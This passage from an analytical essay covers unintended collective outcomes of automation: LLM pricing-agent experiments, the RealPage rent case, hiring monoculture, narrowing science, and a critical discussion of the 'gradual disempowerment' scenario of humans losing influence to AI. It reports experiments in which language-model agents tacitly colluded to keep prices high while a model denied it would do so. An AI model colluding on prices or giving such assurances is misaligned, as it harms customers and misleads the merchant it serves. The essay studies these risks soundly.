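Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer early profits to later ones. The average price hardly changed, although economists would expect price cuts, because a future price war matters less to agents with this preference. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often than before. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, 22 per cent above the competitive level, so the effect remained after two years of progress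 in the models.

Real competitors differ more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time, using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
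| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices therefore depend on who is competing. They almost disappear with five sellers, but they still occur when the models differ in size, because the smaller model follows the larger one's lead. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Both sets of experiments use simple artificial markets. Companies such as Delta Air Lines have only recently begun to use generative AI in pricing, so researchers have little data on the results.

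A merchant who uses such an agent may not want to collude, and could even ask the model beforehand whether it would lead her to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. Several merchants could therefore act in good faith and still overcharge their customers, so "unintended" is more accurate here than it was for the petrol stations.

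Now that these experiments are public, the result is harder to call unforeseen. Daniel Glad, an official responsible for criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A merchant can change her agent's instructions without anyone else's consent. She may not know which wording matters, but she can test the instructions in a simulated market or ask the vendor for evidence that someone has.

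### Landlords with a common adviser

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), property managers gave RealPage private data on their rents, discounts and vacancies. RealPage allegedly used the data to suggest rents to competing managers, and tried several methods to get them to accept its suggestions automatically. The US Justice Department also alleged that some features of the software limited rent decreases.

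If the allegations are true, renters paid more because of a design that RealPage chose and could have changed. On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement that would require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data to determine rents, train its models only on private data at least a year old, and remove or redesign features that limited decreases or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

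The landlords had choices too, since each could refuse to share its data or reject a recommendation. LivCor, one of the landlords that several states sued, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop setting rents with other landlords' private data. In a separate case that renters brought against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A settlement doesn't prove the allegations. In autumn 2026 the court refused to dismiss the states' case against RealPage, which is continuing.

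Keppo and colleagues' result on access to data only partly supports the theory behind the Justice Department's case, although they see it as support. In their experiment, one seller knew less than the other, whereas the settlement would take private data away from all of RealPage's users and still let them see the rents that competitors advertise.

### One good judge or two worse ones

Employers who buy the same screening software can affect each other without coordinating. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a more accurate algorithm can make everyone's decisions worse if everyone uses it. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision makers relying on the same algorithm.

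For example, two firms each hire one person a year from the same applicants, one of whom is outstanding while the rest are adequate. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's manager, judging independently, identifies the outstanding applicant 60 per cent of the time. A screening program identifies her 80 per cent of the time, but if both firms use it, it makes the same mistake for both.

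If both firms rely on managers, the firm that chooses first hires her in 60 years out of 100. In the other 40, the second manager gets a chance and recognises her in 24. One of the firms therefore hires her in 84 years, or 42 years each on average. If both use the program, the first firm hires her in 80 years. In the other 20, the second firm's program overlooks her too, so each firm gets her in only 40 years. The table shows how many years out of 100 a firm hires her:

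| | This firm uses its manager | This firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| The other firm uses its manager | 42 | 56 |
| The other firm uses the program | 36 | 40 |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other does, but when both use it, both end up worse off than if they had kept relying on their managers. This can happen even if the program works properly and is at least as accurate as the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this kind of result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

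However, the loss depends on how accurate the program is and how independently the managers judge. If the program recognised the outstanding applicant more than 84 per cent of the time, its accuracy would outweigh the harm from shared mistakes. If it did so less than 75 per cent of the time, a firm whose competitor used it would do better to keep its manager. The calculation also assumes that managers judge independently, but they may have similar training and prejudices. If their mistakes had a correlation of only about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the firms would do as well with the shared program as with their managers.

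This may be why *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk in the hiring markets it models. The paper derives a mathematical limit on how much total welfare such a market can lose when employers follow shared advice. The result does not cover other models of monoculture.

A small loss to employers can accompany a much larger loss for particular applicants. Suppose the outstanding applicant applies to ten firms. If ten managers judge her independently, each with a 0.4 chance of overlooking her, the chance that all of them do is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten firms use the same program, the chance is 1 in 5. She may also face the same program again the following year. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of this kind of exclusion in hiring.

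Employers could avoid the problem by buying different programs, as long as the programs make different mistakes. If two programs each recognised her 80 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, at least one would recognise her in 96 years out of 100. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.75, that would fall to 84 years, no better than the managers.

Recent measurements suggest that different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two sets of public test results and a résumé-screening task. On one of the public sets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same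 architecture made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed, so employers cannot count on getting independent judgements by using different vendors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are close to the 0.75 in the example, but they are not directly comparable, because forecasting differs from judging applicants and the models had probably seen some of the answers during training. Some questions are also misleading, and people might agree on the wrong answers too. To know whether hiring has become more uniform, researchers would need to compare the models' shared mistakes with those of the recruiters they replace.

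Employers can't easily notice the problem because they rarely learn how good the people they rejected were. An applicant sees her own rejections but not whether one program produced them. An employer can reduce the problem on its own, but its own hiring gets worse. If one of the two firms in the example goes back to relying on its manager, the outstanding applicant is hired in 92 years out of 100 instead of 80. But the firm that switched hires her in 4 fewer of those years, while its competitor hires her in 16 more.

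A vendor with many customers has more power over the result, because it can find out which applicants all of them reject. Courts have begun to consider such vendors' responsibilities. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to pursue a collective case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Their complaint is about age discrimination, however, and an employer or vendor can comply with discrimination law and still contribute to a monoculture.

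### Three times the papers

Scientists also compete, mainly for publications, citations and posts. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened as some scientists began to use AI in their research. For the version later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify those that used AI, and had experts check its judgements. The model identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent.

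On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of subjects by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range than other papers. Scientists who built on an AI paper also engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less than those who built on other papers. Hao and colleagues concluded that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

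They acknowledge that their figures for individual success do not show how much of it AI caused. Scientists with more money, larger teams or more ambition may be quicker to take up AI, and would probably publish more even without it. Similarly, the range of subjects may have narrowed because scientists were already crowding into areas with plentiful data, where AI methods work best. A study could separate these explanations by comparing scientists who gained access to an AI tool by chance with similar scientists who did not.

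Even if using AI caused AI papers to cover a narrower range of subjects, that would not prove that science as a whole had narrowed. In a group of 100 chemists who each write one paper a year on a different subject, ten might take up AI and write three papers each, all on a few subjects with large datasets. The AI papers would cover a much narrower range than the others. But chemistry would lose at most ten of its 100 subjects if the ten gave up their old work, and none if they wrote the AI papers in addition to it. AI papers were less than 1 per cent of the total over the whole period, which limits how much they could have narrowed science so far, though their share has been growing.

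More recent tools may have a different effect. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) found that, among scientists who posted preprints, those who used language models produced more papers and drew on more varied earlier work. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because a scientist can read more widely while working on the same subject as everybody else. But the effects of earlier AI methods may not hold for every new one. The method of Hao and colleagues also misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it, and there are probably many more of them now that language models are common.

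If the narrowing is real, it is the purest case here of an outcome nobody intended. Each scientist chose a method that suited her question or career, and she could not have detected a change of a few per cent across millions of papers. But Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett anticipated it, warning in *Nature* in March 2024 that reliance on AI could lead to scientific "monocultures", in which some methods and questions crowd out the rest.

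Hao and colleagues propose building AI systems that help scientists make new observations and run new experiments instead of only analysing existing data. They also point out that a narrower focus has benefits, because more people check and extend the same results. A funding body that thought the drawbacks outweighed these benefits could pay for data on neglected subjects or give less weight to publication counts. No single funder could redirect world science this way, but a large one could change what it rewards without waiting for the others.

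### Who could have changed the result

The cases differ both in whether anybody aimed at the result and in who could have prevented it:

| Case | Did anyone aim at the result? | Who noticed it? | Who could have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol margins | Owners and vendors wanted higher margins | Economists with public price data | Either owner where there were two stations; legislators |
| Language-model pricing | No, in the experiments | Researchers | Whoever writes the agents' instructions |
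| Rents | RealPage and landlords, according to the lawsuits | Renters and public prosecutors | RealPage; each landlord in part |
| Shared hiring software | No | Researchers, mostly in theory and simulation | Vendors; employers acting together; one employer in part |
| Range of research subjects | No | Researchers comparing millions of papers | Large funders in part |

"Nobody chose it" is true of the narrower range of research and of the mistakes that employers share, to the extent that these have happened outside models and experiments. It also fits the pricing agents, as long as their users do not know what the agents do. It is misleading for petrol prices, because the people who adopted the pricing software wanted higher margins. It is false for rents if the allegations against RealPage are true.

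In any of these cases, people could easily use the "angel trick" of taking charge of one part of a system and disclaiming the rest. A vendor can say that it only recommends prices, and its customer can say that the software set them. Public records make this harder. Economists could study German petrol prices because every station had to report them, and lawyers could sue RealPage because they could identify the company and its customers. Nobody keeps a comparable record of applicants whom the same program rejected at every firm they applied to.

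Someone who could have changed a result may not have been able to make the change last. If RealPage had dropped the disputed features years ago, landlords who liked them might have switched to another vendor that offered them. The same could happen after a court order against one company, unless its competitors expect to be sued too. Public funders face less competitive pressure. A research council that pays for work on neglected subjects may get fewer papers for its money, but that will not bankrupt it.

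## Whether there was any control to lose

Nobody has ever been in charge of English pronunciation, the world grain trade or what counts as good manners. If control is lost whenever nobody directs an outcome, people lost control of most things thousands of years ago. If they never had that control, AI cannot take it from them. Anyone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously has to answer this objection.

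Chin and colleagues attribute it to the computer scientist Edward Lee. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), Lee calls it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He mainly argues against "digital creationism", the belief that every technology results from deliberate design. For most of his 40 years of writing software, he thought of his programs as his own creations, but he came to believe that existing tools, libraries and programming languages had shaped them more than his decisions had. He sees engineers as supplying the mutations in an evolutionary process. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, and badly made ones sink before anyone can copy them, so one could say that the sea designs the boats.

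Lee concludes that people cannot lose control because they never had it. But he adds that they can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. A crew that can nudge a ship onto its chosen course is directing the ship, however slowly it turns. Lee seems to deny only that people control technology as a designer controls a drawing, and Chin and colleagues don't claim that people have that kind of control. He also expects bans on particular technologies to fail, but the ban on ozone-destroying gases worked, so it is too strong to say that people never had control.

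A weaker version of the objection remains, which is that people have sometimes controlled particular outcomes but have never controlled where their economies and cultures were heading as a whole. Chin and colleagues concede much of this when they write that the potential for losing control in their sense has long existed. They also say that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting its goals, which is hard to reconcile with their view that those goals emerge from culture and markets without anyone setting them. If the weaker objection is right, people who fear gradual disempowerment must name something else that people have now and could lose.

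### Boats with fishermen on board

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not suppose that anybody was steering. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. People's actions influence large systems such as economies and states, which in turn shape people's future. At present these systems serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
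2. Two things keep them doing so. People act on them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both of these will weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
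5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse. Firms can use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and the new laws can make them wealthier.
6. If enough systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned if it tends to produce what people want. People align it explicitly by voting and buying, and implicitly because it depends on them.

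Alain's boats illustrate how a process that nobody directs can still be aligned with people's interests. Only boats that float survive the sea, which suits the fishermen because they are on board. If the owners switched to boats without crews, the sea would still sink bad hulls, but builders would soon leave out the bunks, handrails and drinking water. Nobody would have lost control of boat design, since nobody had it, but the process would no longer serve the fishermen.

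A government that taxes wages and recruits soldiers likewise has its own reasons to want a healthy, educated and cooperative population. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, near the end of a war it could not have fought without them, and many historians see a connection. If a state lived on taxes from AI companies and defended itself with drones, its rulers could neglect the population and stay rich and secure. Explicit influence would weaken too, because shoppers can affect what firms produce only if they have money, and most people get theirs from work.

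Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. The evidence on whether such income weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Institutions can apparently outlast the conditions that helped produce them, at least for half a century. But Norway's oil did not replace its workers, so the comparison probably makes the danger look smaller than it is.

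### What Giddens supports

Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* for their first claim. His theory of structuration supports half of it, since he held that people's actions sustain social systems, which in turn set the conditions for later actions. It doesn't support the other half, that the systems serve people fairly well. The boys in Willis's study, for example, helped sustain a system that offered them very little.

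Giddens's idea of the dialectic of control, from the same book, would have served Kulveit and colleagues better. He held that subordinates always have some means of influencing those who depend on them. A manager who needs her staff, for example, has to take some account of what they want. This supports the claim about implicit alignment and also suggests that people whom nobody depends on would have much less influence.

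How well existing systems serve people is an empirical question. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing and suggests that the decline began long before AI. But average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, which would be surprising if economies and states mostly worked against people.

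The sugar estates of the eighteenth-century Caribbean are also a difficult case for implicit alignment. They depended completely on enslaved workers, yet the planters worked many of them to death and bought others. Depending on people's labour gives the powerful a reason to treat them well only if those people can withhold it or are expensive to replace. The rights to leave a job and to organise came largely from laws that people fought for. Implicit alignment therefore depends partly on earlier explicit action, and a government could destroy it by law, even without AI.

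### A safeguard and an unused power

People direct an outcome if it would change to suit them when they wanted something else. Suppose a government builds clinics because factories need healthy workers. If the workers came to care more about shorter hours than about clinics, the government would still have the same reason to build clinics. The workers benefit from the factories' need for them, but they do not direct what the government does. In this respect implicit alignment is a safeguard, and people who lose it have not thereby lost control, though they may be in just as much danger as if they had.

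However, being needed also gives people a power they seldom use. If an economy has 100 workers and needs any 70 of them to keep running, 31 can stop it by walking out. If AI reduces the number of workers the economy needs to 10, stopping it takes 91. If the economy needs none, even all 100 cannot stop it by refusing to work.

| Workers the economy needs | Workers who must walk out to stop it |
|---|---|
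| 70 | 31 |
| 40 | 61 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Workers who have never gone on strike do not direct the economy, but together they could gain some control over it if they organised and agreed on what to ask for. Lee is right that people cannot lose control they never had, but AI can take away this collective means of getting it before anyone has used it.

Everyone together, including the owners, could presumably still switch the machines off, but the workers could no longer do it without the owners.

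### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the part of a country's total income that people earn by working. If an economy comes to depend less on people, one would expect this share to fall. In the American national accounts, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58 per cent of gross domestic income around 1970 to just over half in recent years.

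Other official measures give different numbers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms, government and non-profits, and adds an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from work. On that basis it put labour's share at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Economists also disagree about whether to subtract depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose each year. The argument for subtracting it is that a country can't spend that part of its income without running down its equipment.

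An invented economy shows how much this matters. Its total income is 100. Employees receive 50, and self-employed people receive 10, 6 of it for their work. Depreciation is 16, and the remaining 24 is profits, rent, interest and some taxes. Firms then buy many AI chips, which soon become obsolete, so depreciation rises to 22 and total income to 106. Everyone's pay and profits stay the same.

| Measure of labour's share | Before | After |
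|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay, out of total income | 50% | 47.2% |
| The same, with self-employed people's work added | 56% | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay, out of income after depreciation | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| The same, with self-employed people's work added | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The first two measures fall even though no owner has gained at a worker's expense. Heavy investment in data centres could push down the actual figures in the same way. Most of the long American decline came before companies used much AI, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant firms and earlier kinds of automation. A further fall would be consistent with gradual disempowerment, but would not be enough to show that AI had caused it.

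Labour's share of income can also fall while workers' pay rises. If total income doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, workers' income rises from 60 to 80. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. People could experience relative disempowerment for years while becoming richer.

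More seriously, labour's share measures what people earn, which is only loosely related to whether anybody needs their work. If a law forced the ten firms to keep paying their reviewers after AI had taken over the reviewing, labour's share would not fall, but the reviewers could no longer pressure anyone by striking. A direct measure of the safeguard would estimate how much production would stop, and how soon, if people in a given industry stopped working.

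### People who push back

Scenarios in which people gradually lose influence can make them seem oddly passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this complaint about Kulveit and colleagues and about a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only reinforcing feedback, in which each step makes the next more likely, and ignore feedback that slows the process down. He therefore considers both scenarios technologically determinist.

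Jedlička describes several things that could change the course of events. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, so if they blame AI for layoffs, it may hardly matter politically whether AI caused them. Those who lose their jobs are now often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers displaced in the past. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an upheaval that changes or prevents the development of such AI.

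There are already signs that people will not remain passive. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier that year in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They expect economic pressure to overcome resistance. The disagreement depends largely on how strong each would be, which neither they nor Jedlička estimates.

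To see why, suppose that AI's share of all work would rise by 3 percentage points a year if nobody resisted. The strength of the resistance depends on how many people AI has displaced, because they have a reason to resist, and on how many still do necessary work, because they have the power to. If AI does a share *x* of the work, let resistance reduce the yearly rise by

16*x*(1 − *x*)

percentage points. The table gives the resulting change in AI's share, and also shows what happens if the pressure to adopt AI is 5 points a year instead of 3:

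| AI's share of work | Effect of resistance | Yearly change if pressure is 3 | Yearly change if pressure is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.4 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| 25% | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| 50% | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| 75% | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| 90% | −1.4 | +1.6 | +3.6 |

With the weaker pressure, AI's share climbs to 25 per cent and stays there. If a sudden advance carried it to 60 per cent, resistance would gradually bring it back down. But above 75 per cent, too few people would still be doing necessary work, and the share would rise until AI did everything. With the stronger pressure, resistance slows the rise but never stops it. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that a scenario can include resistance and still end in disempowerment.

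Even if the process stopped at 25 per cent, this would not show that people controlled it, because nobody in the example was aiming for that figure. If the pressure fell to 2 points a year, AI's share would settle at about 15 per cent, although nobody's wishes had changed. The resistance affects where the process stops, but the stopping point does not depend on anyone's goal.

### When resistance becomes direction

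Jedlička's own historical examples include both kinds of case. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. The government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry went on mechanising. The Luddites may have affected when and where owners installed machines, but they did not get the industry they wanted.

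In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers in southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The labourers had a definite goal and partly achieved it, so they had some control over the use of one machine, though very little over their poverty.

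Hollywood's screenwriters are a clearer case. In 2023 they went on strike for nearly five months, partly for limits on AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. They had agreed on a goal, their union could enforce the result, and both sides could renegotiate when the contract expired. They also had leverage because the studios could not make enough new programmes without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that leverage away.

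Jedlička shows convincingly that people are likely to resist and that the future could branch in many directions. The weak point in his argument is whether resistance would still work. Some of the strongest forms of resistance have worked because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers willing to fire on protesters. If AI replaces both, later protesters may be just as angry but have less power. They would still have votes, courts and public opinion, and people who saw the danger early could use their labour as leverage while employers still needed it.

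Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He says that upheavals have indeterminate outcomes, that a failed revolt may strengthen what it opposed, and that people could still lose control permanently. His criticism is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of a smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues could accept it and still argue that the risk is substantial.

Differences between countries raise a similar problem. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One keeps people in most jobs and grows 2 per cent a year, while the other does not and grows 3 per cent. After 50 years the first economy will be about 61 per cent the size of the second. The first country could afford its choice for decades, as Jedlička would expect, but it would face growing pressure to abandon it.

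### Why noticing may not be enough

In the ten-firm example, managers who noticed a problem still needed to be able to rely on one another and a way to enforce an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues add that the same process may weaken whoever would do the enforcing. People losing economic power could try to protect it through the state or by changing what their culture approves of. But companies that gained by replacing people would also have reasons to influence the state and the culture, and more money to do it with. If they succeeded, they could replace more people and become even richer.

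Suppose a legislature could fine any of the ten firms for dismissing its reviewers. Once the firms were together saving $30 million a year, they could spend some of it on lobbying against the fine, while the reviewers' union would be losing members and dues. The legislature might also come to depend on taxes from the AI companies that supplied the firms. Each year of delay would then make the fine harder to pass.

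The argument has limits. The ten firms end up losing money, so they might lobby for the fine instead. Companies also often want different things, and politicians can win elections by opposing unpopular industries. Kulveit and colleagues describe a way coordination could fail that is plausible enough to plan for, but they have not shown that it usually would. Their argument still suggests that people should not wait for clear proof of disempowerment before they act, because by then they may be less able to.

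### Giving control away on purpose

People might also hand over control willingly. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. People Mills describes as proponents of this view say that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive far less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many other decisions even if they made them worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

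Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report.

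People can delegate a task without losing control of the result. A taxi passenger doesn't drive, but she chooses the destination and can change her mind on the way. She keeps control of where she goes as long as she can tell whether the car is going where she wants and can get out if it isn't. Similarly, voters who hand a decision to AI would keep control of the outcome if they could judge the results and take the decision back.

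The payments company Klarna was able to take back a task it had given to AI. Chin and colleagues describe how it let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service and reported that the assistant did the work of 700 people. Service got worse in unusual cases, and its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna could do this because it noticed the decline and could still find people who knew how to do the job.

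The second of these conditions may not last. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. These people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. The test measured performance just after the assistant disappeared, so it doesn't show that anybody lost a skill for good. But if people stop practising a task for a generation, their right to take it back may be of very little use. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then also be unable to judge the results.

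Amodei's distinction works for a single case, since a program that designs a drug does not govern anyone. It is harder to apply when many people delegate similar tasks. A landlord who lets software set the rent has delegated a task, and so has an employer who lets it screen applicants. If nearly all landlords and employers do the same, software will largely determine where people can afford to live and who finds work. People usually expect to influence both through politics, and no one will have decided to hand them over to software.

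Some of this acceptance may also be reluctant. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could stop it from arriving.

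Someone who hands over control for this reason is much like a manager who replaces her reviewers because she expects the other nine to replace theirs. Both choose their own action but would prefer a different outcome. The manager can work out her losses from a table, though, while the person handing over control relies on a forecast of what everyone else will do. Believing such a forecast can help make it true. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If the people building AI stop looking for alternatives to a handover because they believe there are none, they make the handover more likely.
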